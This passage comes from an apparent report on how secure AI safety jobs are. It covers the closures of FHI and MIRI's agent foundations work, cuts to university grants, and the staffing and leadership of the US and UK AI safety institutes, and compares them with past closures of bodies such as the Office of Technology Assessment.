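Sandberg was sad to see FHI close and thought it could have achieved far more, but he warned that organisations can lose their mission and keep using resources that would do more good elsewhere, which is an argument for closing some institutes. At a farewell gathering, Ord pointed out that FHI had far outlasted its original three years and that many of the organisations it had inspired were doing well.

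This argument applies better to MIRI's research than to FHI. Suppose an institute's leaders believe a team has a 1% chance of solving its problem in time, and that spending the same money elsewhere would have a 2% chance of success. They should move the money, even if the researchers are excellent and have spent ten years on the problem. Continuing to fund the team out of loyalty would also mislead donors, who would reasonably assume the leaders still believed in the work.

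MIRI's decision to end agent foundations is open to doubt because it depended heavily on Soares and Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance that a mathematical theory will one day make AI safe, which nobody can measure. If the decision was a mistake, it would be hard to reverse, because the team's members had to find separate funding and could not easily regroup. When experts disagree this much about a subject, it is safer for several organisations to support it, so that one leader's change of mind does not end the work everywhere.

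FHI closed because its relationship with Oxford had failed, not because its research had. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, and that the end came as a relief. A planned departure at that point would probably have been better for his staff, who could have looked for a new home together while donors were enthusiastic and the team was nearly complete. Instead, they left one at a time as their contracts ran out.

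Even a sound decision to close can hurt employees. Donors can move their money to a better project within months, but a specialist may need years to learn another subject. An institute with two years of reserves could afford to help, for example by paying researchers for six months after their project ends or by giving a departing team its first year's budget. It is not known whether MIRI offered its team this kind of help.

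## How secure are university posts in AI safety?

Tenured professors have some of the most secure jobs in AI safety, but most people in their research groups do not. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute by letting contracts run out. Even a university that wants to keep its researchers may be unable to pay them once an outside grant ends. In 2025 the US government ended more than 1,500 research grants early, mostly in subjects far from AI safety.

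### Who holds a secure post?

In UK universities, 64% of research-only staff had fixed-term contracts in 2024-25, according to Times Higher Education's *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*. Among academics who both taught and did research, 94% had open-ended contracts. A postdoc is therefore about ten times as likely as a lecturer to have a contract with an end date, even if both study the same AI model.

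The 64% figure probably understates the problem. After four years on successive fixed-term contracts, UK employees normally become permanent unless the employer can justify another fixed-term contract. But if a grant pays for the post, the university can still make the researcher redundant when the money ends.

The American Association of University Professors estimates that 68% of US faculty held posts outside the tenure system in autumn 2021, while 24% were full-time and tenured. This is the closest US equivalent of the UK figure, but it includes many part-time teachers and leaves out most postdocs.

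| Post | Usual source of pay | Likely result if a major grant ends |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | University budget | Keeps the job but may lose the team |
| Tenure-track professor | University budget | Keeps the job for now, with less research to show at the tenure review |
| Doctoral student | Grant, fellowship or teaching | Often gets other funding or teaching work, at least for a while |
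| Postdoc or research fellow | Grant or fellowship | Contract ends early or the university does not renew it |
| Centre manager | Donations, grants and overheads | Depends on the centre's other income |

Even tenured professors can lose some pay if their grants end. US universities commonly pay them for nine months of the year, and many professors use grants to cover part of the summer.

Centre managers are also exposed to changes in overheads, the money a funder pays towards buildings and administration. In May 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, tried to cap overheads at 15% of a grant's direct costs. A university with a 55% rate would have received about $150,000 in overheads on $1 million of direct costs, instead of $550,000. A federal court struck down the cap, but NSF (2025) said it would add a term to new grants allowing it to apply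 the cap if the courts later permitted it.

### How a lost grant reaches a salary

When NSF terminates a grant, it emails the university and changes the grant's end date. It covers only costs incurred up to that date. Researchers cannot appeal to NSF if the stated reason is a change of priorities, because the agency isn't accusing them of wrongdoing. From the next day, the university must find another way to pay the staff on the grant or let them go.

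Some universities offer bridging money, which pays staff temporarily while a professor looks for a new grant. The University of California, Santa Barbara, could not afford a campus-wide scheme. In *Grant Terminations Update* (May 2025), Marshall, Grafton and colleagues told deans that the university would try to ensure that doctoral students could finish the academic year. They asked professors to look for other funds and told them to consult the personnel offices about non-student staff.

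Harvard set aside $250 million for research, and its Faculty of Arts and Sciences offered to cover 80% of the operating expenses of tenure-track professors' terminated grants, plus tuition and stipends for affected graduate students, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Research Is at Risk in Harvard’s Federal Funding Cuts?* (2025). The programme was for one year, with a possible extension. The Faculty warned in *FAS Research Continuity Support* (2025) that the university's own money could not replace federal support in the long term. Harvard's engineering school, which teaches computer science, set separate rules.

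Both universities singled out doctoral students for help. A postdoc's salary was more likely to depend on how the professor divided the remaining money. Maddy Jalbert, who was testing ways to counter online misinformation, lost her own NSF fellowship eight months into a two-year appointment, according to Eos.

Suppose Mei, a postdoc in AI interpretability, loses her funding at the same point. She costs the university $8,000 a month, including benefits. Her professor has $48,000 that he can spend freely, enough to pay her for six of her remaining 16 months. But the grant also paid a doctoral student, who costs $4,000 a month. The professor could keep both for four months, or let Mei go and keep the student for a year.

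A suspension can be harder to plan for, because the grant still exists but the money stops. One UCLA researcher had $750,000 frozen in 2025 and could not pay the staff of his new laboratory (UCLA, 2025). If he had laid them off, the money might have returned a month later with nobody left to do the work. Laboratories can also lose staff when payments are late. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) describes a 40-person team at Yale that had lost many members while waiting for NSF money and expected layoffs.

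Most soft-money posts probably end more quietly, when a grant runs its full term, and no list of terminated grants includes these losses.

### The 2025 terminations

NSF began cancelling grants en masse in April 2025, and the first rounds ended about 430 grants worth $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). By late August, the volunteer-run database Grant Witness listed 1,552 cancelled grants with about $860 million unspent, and 417 more that might have been reinstated, according to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025). Other totals exceed $1 billion, probably in part because they include money researchers had already spent.

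NSF said it had ended grants that did not fit its priorities, including work on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. Records from 2025 suggest that people outside the agency chose some of the grants to end. An official linked to the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of misinformation grants to terminate, according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026). He also used a list from the Florida governor's office. Good results would have done little to protect a researcher whose grant was on such a list.

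Whether researchers got their grants back depended partly on where they worked. Six University of California researchers brought a class action, and Judge Rita Lin ruled in their favour in June 2025, according to Science (2025). NSF then reinstated grants across the university's campuses.

A national lawsuit against the National Science Foundation has achieved less. In September 2025 Judge Jia Cobb refused to block the terminations while the case continued, partly because complaints about past terminations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. In March 2026 she allowed part of the case to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). By September 2026 both sides had asked her to decide the case without a trial, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American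 Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*.

University staff can lose their jobs even if their employer wins in court. Harvard had its frozen funds back by November 2025, but by then it had laid off staff in waves and some laboratories had closed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s Funds Are Back. Can Its Scientists Trust the Government Again?* (2025). NSF had to issue guidance for universities where a grant's lead researcher had left before the grant was reinstated.

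A grant may be interrupted again even after a court restores it. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, claiming that the university had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. NSF had terminated two of the 18 grants in 2025 and a court had restored them, according to Ross (2026), in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*.

### Did the cuts reach AI safety?

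NSF does not seem to have targeted technical AI safety for cuts. It terminated some work close to the field, such as research on detecting deepfakes, but about 1,100 of the roughly 1,700 grants it had ended by late May 2025 were in education and social science, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). AI remained an agency priority. The University of Arizona announced that NSF had given Xiaolong Ma, an assistant professor, a five-year, $500,000 award to develop safety protocols for generative AI. That is $100,000 a year, roughly the cost of one doctoral student including tuition and overheads.

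Safety researchers were more at risk from cuts aimed at their universities. NSF had earlier announced $10.9 million for 11 projects on safe AI systems, four of which involved Harvard, UCLA or Berkeley. It terminated nearly 200 grants at Harvard as part of a wider government action against the university, and later suspended grants at UCLA and Berkeley. If Harvard's project on the theory of generative AI safety was still running, its grant was probably among those terminated. It is unclear what happened to the other three projects.

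Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in that programme, so some university safety posts depend on the same fortune as many nonprofit jobs. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1 million over two years for AI interpretability and safety research at Harvard. A grant like this can protect a group from a change of government only until the two years end.

Other AI researchers are looking for more sources of money. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin told The Wall Street Journal (2026) that he was approaching foundations and various companies. Company funding may make a group less dependent on NSF, but it also makes the group's jobs more sensitive to a fall in the technology market.

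### Fewer new grants in 2026

The shortage of new grants may matter more than the terminations to people seeking a university post now. By 17 September 2026, NSF had made 6,200 awards in the financial year, down from 8,600 by the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over a Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*).

Congress had not cut the budget nearly that much. It gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, but the agency withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

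NSF also used to fund many grants in yearly instalments, but now usually commits the full amount at the start, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Nature article. The same budget therefore supports fewer new projects. Researchers who win one of these grants depend less on next year's budget, though NSF can still terminate the grant.

An NSF employee told *Nature* that much of the withheld money would go to a programme covering fields such as AI and advanced materials, so AI researchers may do better than most. But the money may not reach the university groups that usually receive it. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that NSF's six traditional research directorates, including computing, lost a combined 16% between 2024 and 2026. All six fell by more than the 5% limit Congress had set.

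NSF's 2027 budget is still undecided, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026. The president requested $3.96 billion, House appropriators proposed $7 billion and Senate appropriators proposed about $8.83 billion, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Even the Senate's figure would not guarantee more posts, because NSF has just shown that it can withhold money Congress provides.

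### Redundancies at UK universities

UK universities are cutting jobs because of their own financial problems. In the year to October 2025, they announced plans to cut 12,230 jobs and make further savings that could eliminate about 3,200 more, according to a union count in Times Higher Education's *Cuts equivalent to 15,000 jobs planned at UK universities* (2025). Another estimate, based partly on a survey of only 349 workers, puts the number of people affected at about 20,000, including those who left through voluntary schemes (Times Higher Education's *UK university job cuts put at 20,000 after full impact ‘hidden’*).

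The official figures show a much smaller fall so far. The number of academics fell 0.9% in 2024-25, from 246,930 to 244,755, while the number of professors rose slightly (Times Higher Education, *Number of academics working in the UK falls for first time*, 2026). The union's count also covers other staff and includes planned cuts that may happen later or not at all. But the official figures end before many of the recent cuts, and disputes over redundancies continued at Lincoln and Northumbria in June 2026 (Times Higher Education, *Job cuts fuel staff discontent at Lincoln and Northumbria*, 2026).

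Most academics who lost their jobs in 2024-25 were in temporary or teaching-focused posts (Times Higher Education, *Teaching-only and temporary roles bear brunt of UK jobs cull*, 2026). None of these counts separates AI safety researchers from other staff. A permanent lecturer in computer science is probably safer than the headlines suggest, but a research fellow on a two-year contract has more reason to worry.

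### Is academia the safe choice?

Academia is a safe choice for people who already have tenure, but tenure takes a long time to get. A US doctorate usually takes five or six years. With two years as a postdoc and about six more before the tenure review, someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 could get tenure in about 2040. Until then, their job would depend on several funding decisions, and many people with doctorates never get a tenure-track post.

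One argument for the academic route is that an insecure post isn't necessarily a bad career risk. A doctorate keeps its value after the funding ends, because it is normally required for a professorship and helps with many research jobs in companies and government. Papers, co-authors and a well-known university's name on a CV also outlast the contract. A postdoc who loses her job after two productive years may be in a better position than someone who spent those years at a small nonprofit that published nothing.

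That is a good argument for a doctorate, but a weaker one for a series of postdocs. Each new postdoc adds less to a CV than the first, and a university affiliation loses much of its practical value when access to computers, the library and colleagues ends. Qualifications also help less when many similar people lose their jobs at once, as they would after a national cut in research grants. And a doctorate takes years at low pay, during which the student could have been saving money or gaining experience in a safety job that doesn't require a doctorate.

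The timing of a funding loss also matters, because a half-finished doctorate is worth far less than a completed one. A student six months from finishing has good reason to borrow money or take on teaching to stay. A first-year student who loses the same grant has less to gain from staying and might do better to take a job elsewhere.

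## How stable are jobs at the UK and US government institutes?

Jobs at the two institutes have so far been more stable than the institutes' names and leadership. Neither seems to have had a mass layoff of technical staff, even though the UK changed government in 2024 and the United States made deep cuts to its federal workforce in 2025. But the US institute has lost three directors since February 2025, and its budget is about an eighth of the UK institute's.

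### The US institute under Biden and Trump

The US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024 and reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left about two weeks after President Trump took office in January 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and later joined Anthropic.

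Trump had already repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but that did not abolish the institute, as Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. The greater threat appeared to be a plan to dismiss NIST's probationary employees. Lawfare put their number at 497, roughly 15% of NIST's staff of about 3,400, and cited an Axios report that the cuts might "gut" the institute.

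The actual cut was much smaller. On 3 March 2025 the Commerce Department fired 73 probationary employees at NIST, and 42 of them worked in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Axios (2025) reported that the 73 included no technical staff.

No public count shows how many of the people fired worked at the AI Safety Institute. The number was at most 31 and probably only a few or none, because NIST has many other offices and testing AI models is technical work. This excludes anyone who resigned because they expected to be fired.

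The courts gave the fired employees little lasting help. Just before the firings, a California court ruled that the government's personnel office could not order agencies to dismiss people, but the ruling concerned other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). A Maryland court then ordered several departments, including Commerce, to take back probationary employees they had dismissed. An appeals court suspended that order in April, and Commerce dismissed many of them again.

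In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the center stayed inside NIST (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*), so the staff kept the same employer.

### Two directors in four months

A March presentation (NIST, 2026) listed the center's chief of staff but no director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then at Anthropic, but he was gone within days.

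Accounts of what happened differ. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says he had been in the job for four days. The Commerce Department said it decided "to move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

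The Post's explanation is more convincing, because the department gave no other reason and Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. But Burns's career was public, so the officials who chose him presumably knew about it and did not expect it to matter. Many people qualified to test advanced models have worked at a frontier lab, and they cannot easily predict which lab will be out of favour when they start a government job.

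Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July 2026 after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*, although the department's April statement had called him simply "the next Director". NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the department expected to announce a successor within weeks.

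It had still not done so by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. No appointment seems to have followed by early December.

An empty director's post does not directly threaten the people who run the tests, but it may leave nobody with time to defend their work, since Raman also has to manage the rest of NIST. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name the center among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. The center would have been an obvious choice because it already tested models' hacking abilities.

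### The plan to move officials to the White House

By October 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, around the time Burns left, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center.

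It is unclear whether the three have formally moved. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

The officials' job security would depend heavily on how they were transferred. A federal employee on "detail" works temporarily for another office but keeps their permanent post and its protections. If an employee instead resigns to take a political appointment at the White House, the president can usually dismiss them at any time, and they have no right to return to NIST.

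Within six weeks of the report, one of the two supervisors was about to change. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's AI czar, would run the cyber office temporarily while Kirsten Davies sought Senate confirmation as its permanent head, according to DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026).

Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement might lead the center to soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year. If each employee costs $250,000 including benefits and office space, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

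More money would make the jobs safer while the administration stayed interested, but it would also tie them more closely to one president, whose term ends in January 2029. If a new administration saw some staff as part of Trump's White House, they could end up in the position Burns was in because of Anthropic.

### The UK institute since 2023

The UK institute began as a temporary project. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and later appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

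Labour took power from the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. There were no reports of dismissals, and Hogarth and most of the senior team stayed.

The UK institute has also changed directors. Its first, Oliver Ilott, left, and Adam Beaumont, from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in 2025. But Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had both been there since before the institute changed its name. A researcher hired in 2024 could therefore have worked for the same technical leaders under two governments' plans for the institute.

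The Associated Press comparison implies that the UK institute has about $80 million a year, or roughly £60 million. That fits the government's 2025 spending review, which set aside about £240 million for the institute over several years. Long contracts are easier to offer with multi-year funding than with the annual budgets Congress passes, though a chancellor can reopen the settlement. Some of the money pays for computing and grants to outside researchers rather than jobs at the institute.

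By 2025 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff. That year it advertised technical jobs paying between about £65,000 and £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what frontier labs pay. Roughly half of that pay was a special allowance for technical skills.

Because of the allowance, a researcher could keep a secure job but lose much of her pay. Suppose she earns £105,000, made up of a £56,000 basic salary and a £49,000 allowance. If the institute closed her team, the department might find her another civil service post, but if that post did not need her technical skills, she could lose the allowance and be left with little more than half her former pay.

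### Staffing, leadership and output compared

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Current name | AI Security Institute, since February 2025 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, since autumn 2026 |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Leadership since February 2025 | At least one change of director; other senior staff stayed | Three directors left; an acting head since July 2026 |
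| Known dismissals of staff | None reported | At most 31 in March 2025, probably far fewer |
| Known orders to stop publishing | None reported | Reported in June 2026 |

The two institutes fared very differently after they were renamed, so a new name is weak evidence about whether jobs are at risk. Budget and leadership stability are more informative. The US center has also "experienced departures", according to the Associated Press, which did not say how many. The center's budget would cover about 40 people at most, so five resignations would be a serious loss.

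Output is harder to compare because accounts differ on what the US center publishes. In June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center. In a letter that month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible. A few weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities.

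The center's assessments of three Chinese models were published in 2026, so the Associated Press went too far when it wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST (2026) released the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July. The US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3 together the same month, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the center published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September.

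NIST has kept issuing guidance too. In October it helped publish ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) summarises them. On 24 November the center released a draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task. The public can comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

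All three of those assessments are of Chinese models. The most likely explanation is that the restriction applies to results for American models, or at least that the center has become much more cautious about them. In late 2026, the center was still doing work that needed skilled staff.

Restrictions on publishing can harm a researcher's career. Someone who spends two years testing American models may leave with no public reports to show another employer, and may not be allowed to describe the results in an interview. The UK institute released a long report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025, and its researchers regularly publish papers under their own names. If both institutes closed, the UK researchers would probably find it easier to show employers what they can do.

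### Why new and temporary staff go first

Governments often cut probationary staff first because it is quick. A US agency that wants to cut permanent posts to save money must carry out a formal "reduction in force". The agency ranks staff by type of appointment, military service, length of service and performance, and normally gives 60 days' notice.

An agency can dismiss a probationary employee with a short letter, and the employee can appeal only on narrow grounds, such as discrimination based on party politics. Since an executive order of April 2025, the job also ends automatically unless the agency certifies that keeping the employee is in the public interest.

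New institutes are especially exposed to this kind of cut, as GZERO Media pointed out in 2025. Suppose an institute hires 20 people a year, nobody leaves, and probation lasts two years. All 40 employees are on probation at the end of the second year, and 40 out of 100 are at the end of the fifth. If the institute then doubles in size, a large share of its staff will be new again. Job applicants usually take rapid growth as a good sign, but it can increase the number of people a new administration could easily remove.

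Staff on fixed terms can lose their jobs if nobody renews their appointments, as happened at the Future of Humanity Institute. In a US reduction in force, fixed-term staff generally rank below permanent staff for retention.

UK law gives fixed-term staff somewhat more protection. Failing to renew a contract counts as a dismissal, so someone with enough service can challenge it as unfair. Permanent civil servants have even more protection. If their work ends, the department normally has to look for another post for them before making them redundant, and redundancy pay rises with length of service.

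Specialists on loan from a university or nonprofit may be safer than either group if their home employer has promised in writing to take them back. If the institute closes, they return to their old job.

Even long-serving US officials have less protection than they used to. A rule finalized in early 2026 lets the president move posts that influence policy into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, where staff lose most of their appeal rights. It is unclear whether this will affect anyone at the center, but someone who tests models is less likely to be moved than someone who advises on how to respond to the results.

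### Would a law make the jobs safer?

No act of Congress or Parliament seems to require either institute to exist. The two governments created them by executive decision, and later ministers or officials could rename or close them in the same way. Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress to replace the AI Safety Institute in 2025.

If Congress wrote the center into law, closing it would be slower and more public, because a commerce secretary could not abolish it with just an announcement. The law could also list tasks the center must carry out. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has called for making it a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. Axios (2025) reported that in early 2025 he was also planning a bill to rename it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Democrats will control the House from January, so he will need their support.

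In the UK, Labour ministers said in 2024 that they intended to make the institute an independent statutory body, but no law doing so appears to have passed. Such a law would offer less protection than its American equivalent, because a UK government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal it.

A statute also protects an organisation better than it protects its staff. Congress can authorise a center but underfund it, or the parent agency can withhold the money, as the National Science Foundation did in 2026. A president can leave the director's post empty or appoint someone who disagrees with the center's work.

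In the March 2025 dismissals at NIST, finishing probation would probably have protected a new recruit more than having an employer backed by law. The semiconductor programme had an act of Congress behind it and billions of dollars to distribute, while the AI Safety Institute had neither. Yet the semiconductor offices lost 42 people, which one dismissed employee said was two-thirds of the programme's staff, according to Nextgov/FCW. The institute lost few if any.

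## What do abolished science-advice bodies suggest about the institutes' future?

Abolished science-advice bodies suggest that the AI institutes are most at risk after a change of government, and that doing good work cheaply may not save them. The US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the UK government closed the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution in 2011. In both cases, politicians praised the work of the body they were closing. The US Agency for Health Care Policy and Research nearly lost its funding in 1995 but survived after giving up the work that had earned it enemies.

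The AI institutes have some protection that these bodies lacked. Governments can use the institutes' tests to guard against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and some AI companies have agreed to the testing. But a government that wants the tests could have another agency run them.

### How often do US agencies close?

Government agencies are less permanent than many people assume. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) studied 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the government's official manual. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. His article gives the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

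Herbert Kaufman's earlier study counted only 27 closures among 421 agencies. Lewis argued that Kaufman's method made agencies look too durable because it missed any that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count a change of name alone, so the US AI institute's 2025 renaming would not have qualified.

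Lewis's data cover about 6,500 agency-years, over which agencies ended at an average rate of about 3.9% a year. At that rate, about two-thirds of agencies would survive their first ten years. Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model to find out which agencies were most at risk. The model estimates how much a feature raises or lowers an agency's risk of ending in a given year, without assuming how that risk changes as agencies get older.

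| Feature | Estimated effect on the yearly risk of ending |
|---|---|
| President from a different party than when the agency began | About 67% higher |
| One party controls both the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
| The country is at war | About 2.6 times as high |
| Designed to be temporary | About 3.7 times as high |
| Created by an act of Congress, not by executive action | About half as high |
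| Has its own line in the budget | No clear effect |

The risk more than tripled when one party created an agency while in full control of government and the other party later gained full control. Lewis's explanation is that opponents who fail to stop an agency's creation try to abolish it once they win power.

Neither AI institute has a statute, and the protection a statute gives adds up over the years. Suppose an agency with a statute has a 2% chance of ending each year, and a similar agency without one has a 4% chance. Over ten years, those chances grow to about 18% and 34%.

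Lewis found no clear effect of budget size either, though he had expected small agencies to be easier to close. This is mildly good news for the US institute, but his data leave out offices too small to appear in the manual.

Closing an agency does not always eliminate its jobs. In 1995 Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines, along with its jobs and most of its functions. The same Congress also ended the independence of the National Biological Service, which was in the same department, but most of that agency's staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey.

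### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain the likely effects of new technologies. Members of Congress wanted their own source of advice because most of the government's experts worked for the president. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw the office, which produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

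OTA's budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. For most of its last decade, the law limited it to 143 employees, though it relied heavily on contractors.

The election of November 1994 triggered OTA's closure. Republicans won both chambers of Congress after promising to cut government. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the House's spending bill for Congress, called the closure "legislative rightsizing". He said that OTA had done a good job but that other bodies could do the same work, including the Congressional Research Service and Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office.

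Critics had also complained for years that OTA was slow and biased. Some reports took 18 months or more, and Congress had sometimes made its decision by then. In the 1980s, OTA angered conservatives by doubting that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman and physicist, later replied that OTA had simply said what it saw clearly about the technology.

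OTA had defenders in both parties. The Republican Henry Hyde supported a plan by his colleague Amo Houghton to move OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service. The plan would have cut 50 of about 190 jobs and reduced the budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that the House had adopted such a transfer, but opposed it on the grounds that a merger would harm the research service. The transfer never took effect.

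The roughly 140 jobs that Houghton's plan might have saved also disappeared, partly because senators wanted to protect another agency. Congress gave OTA $3.6 million to close down, and OTA's money ran out in February 1996. Closing it saved at most about $22 million a year, before counting the cost of getting similar advice elsewhere.

OTA's reputation for balance may even have left it with few committed supporters. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in his 1996 history, *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, that OTA had learned to be neutral because it served rival parties and committees. Many members of Congress could respect such an office without being willing to give up anything else to save it.

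### Why nobody revived OTA

OTA closed because Congress stopped funding it, but Congress never repealed the 1972 law that set out the office's powers, board and duties. Congress could therefore reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a new board, without passing another founding law.

Supporters have tried several times to revive OTA. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out. One obstacle was that many Republicans still thought OTA had been biased towards liberal policies. Another was budget constraints, which led a Senate committee in 2007 to build up the Government Accountability Office's work on technology instead of setting up a separate office.

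That choice made OTA harder to revive, because its opponents could point to a working substitute. In 2018, Congress commissioned a study of its need for scientific advice, but the expert panel did not evaluate reopening OTA. Panel member Michael McCord explained that Congress had chosen not to reopen it for 25 years, and that this raised doubts about whether a new OTA would keep its support.

For a long time, the substitute for OTA was much smaller. The Government Accountability Office published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, less than one a year. In 2019 it set up a new science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 staff to as many as 140. Congress may have recovered something close to OTA's size about 25 years later, too late for most of the people who lost their jobs in 1995.

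Congress had other sources of advice in the meantime, but they were imperfect. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor, pointed out in 2006 that the National Academies usually recommend a single course of action, while many members of Congress want a neutral account of their options. Universities produce good research, but it seldom arrives when Congress needs it or in a form that busy staff can use.

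### The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution

Harold Wilson's government set up the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution in 1970 to advise on pollution and possible future dangers to the environment. It had 14 part-time members and a small secretariat (Lawton, Owens and Eddy, 2006, *The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution*). John Lawton chaired the commission, so the paper is an insider's account, but the commission clearly influenced policy. Its 1983 report on lead persuaded the government to reverse its position and support lead-free petrol. In 2000 it proposed a 60% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, which became a government goal.

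The commission also did well in official reviews. A review in 2000 found that it was the most cost-effective way to get this kind of advice (Hansard, 2000). In 2007, independent consultants found that the government still needed the commission. In response, the environment department promised it a stable budget for the spending period then under way, starting with about £1 million for 2008-09 (Defra's *Response to the review of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution*, 2008).

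The promise came from a Labour government, which lost power in May 2010. The new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats made cutting the budget deficit its priority. On 22 July the environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, announced that she intended to abolish the commission the following year. In her written statement (Defra, 2010), she said that few organisations could give environmental advice in 1970, but the government now had many to turn to, such as the Royal Society and the research councils.

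The government reviewed more than 900 public bodies that year, including the commission, and planned to abolish 199. It said it would keep a body independent if the body met any one of three tests: it did technical work, needed to be politically impartial, or had to establish facts independently (UK Government's *Post Legislative Scrutiny of Public Bodies Act 2011*). The commission arguably met all three. Spelman's reason for closing it was that others could do the work, which none of the tests addressed.

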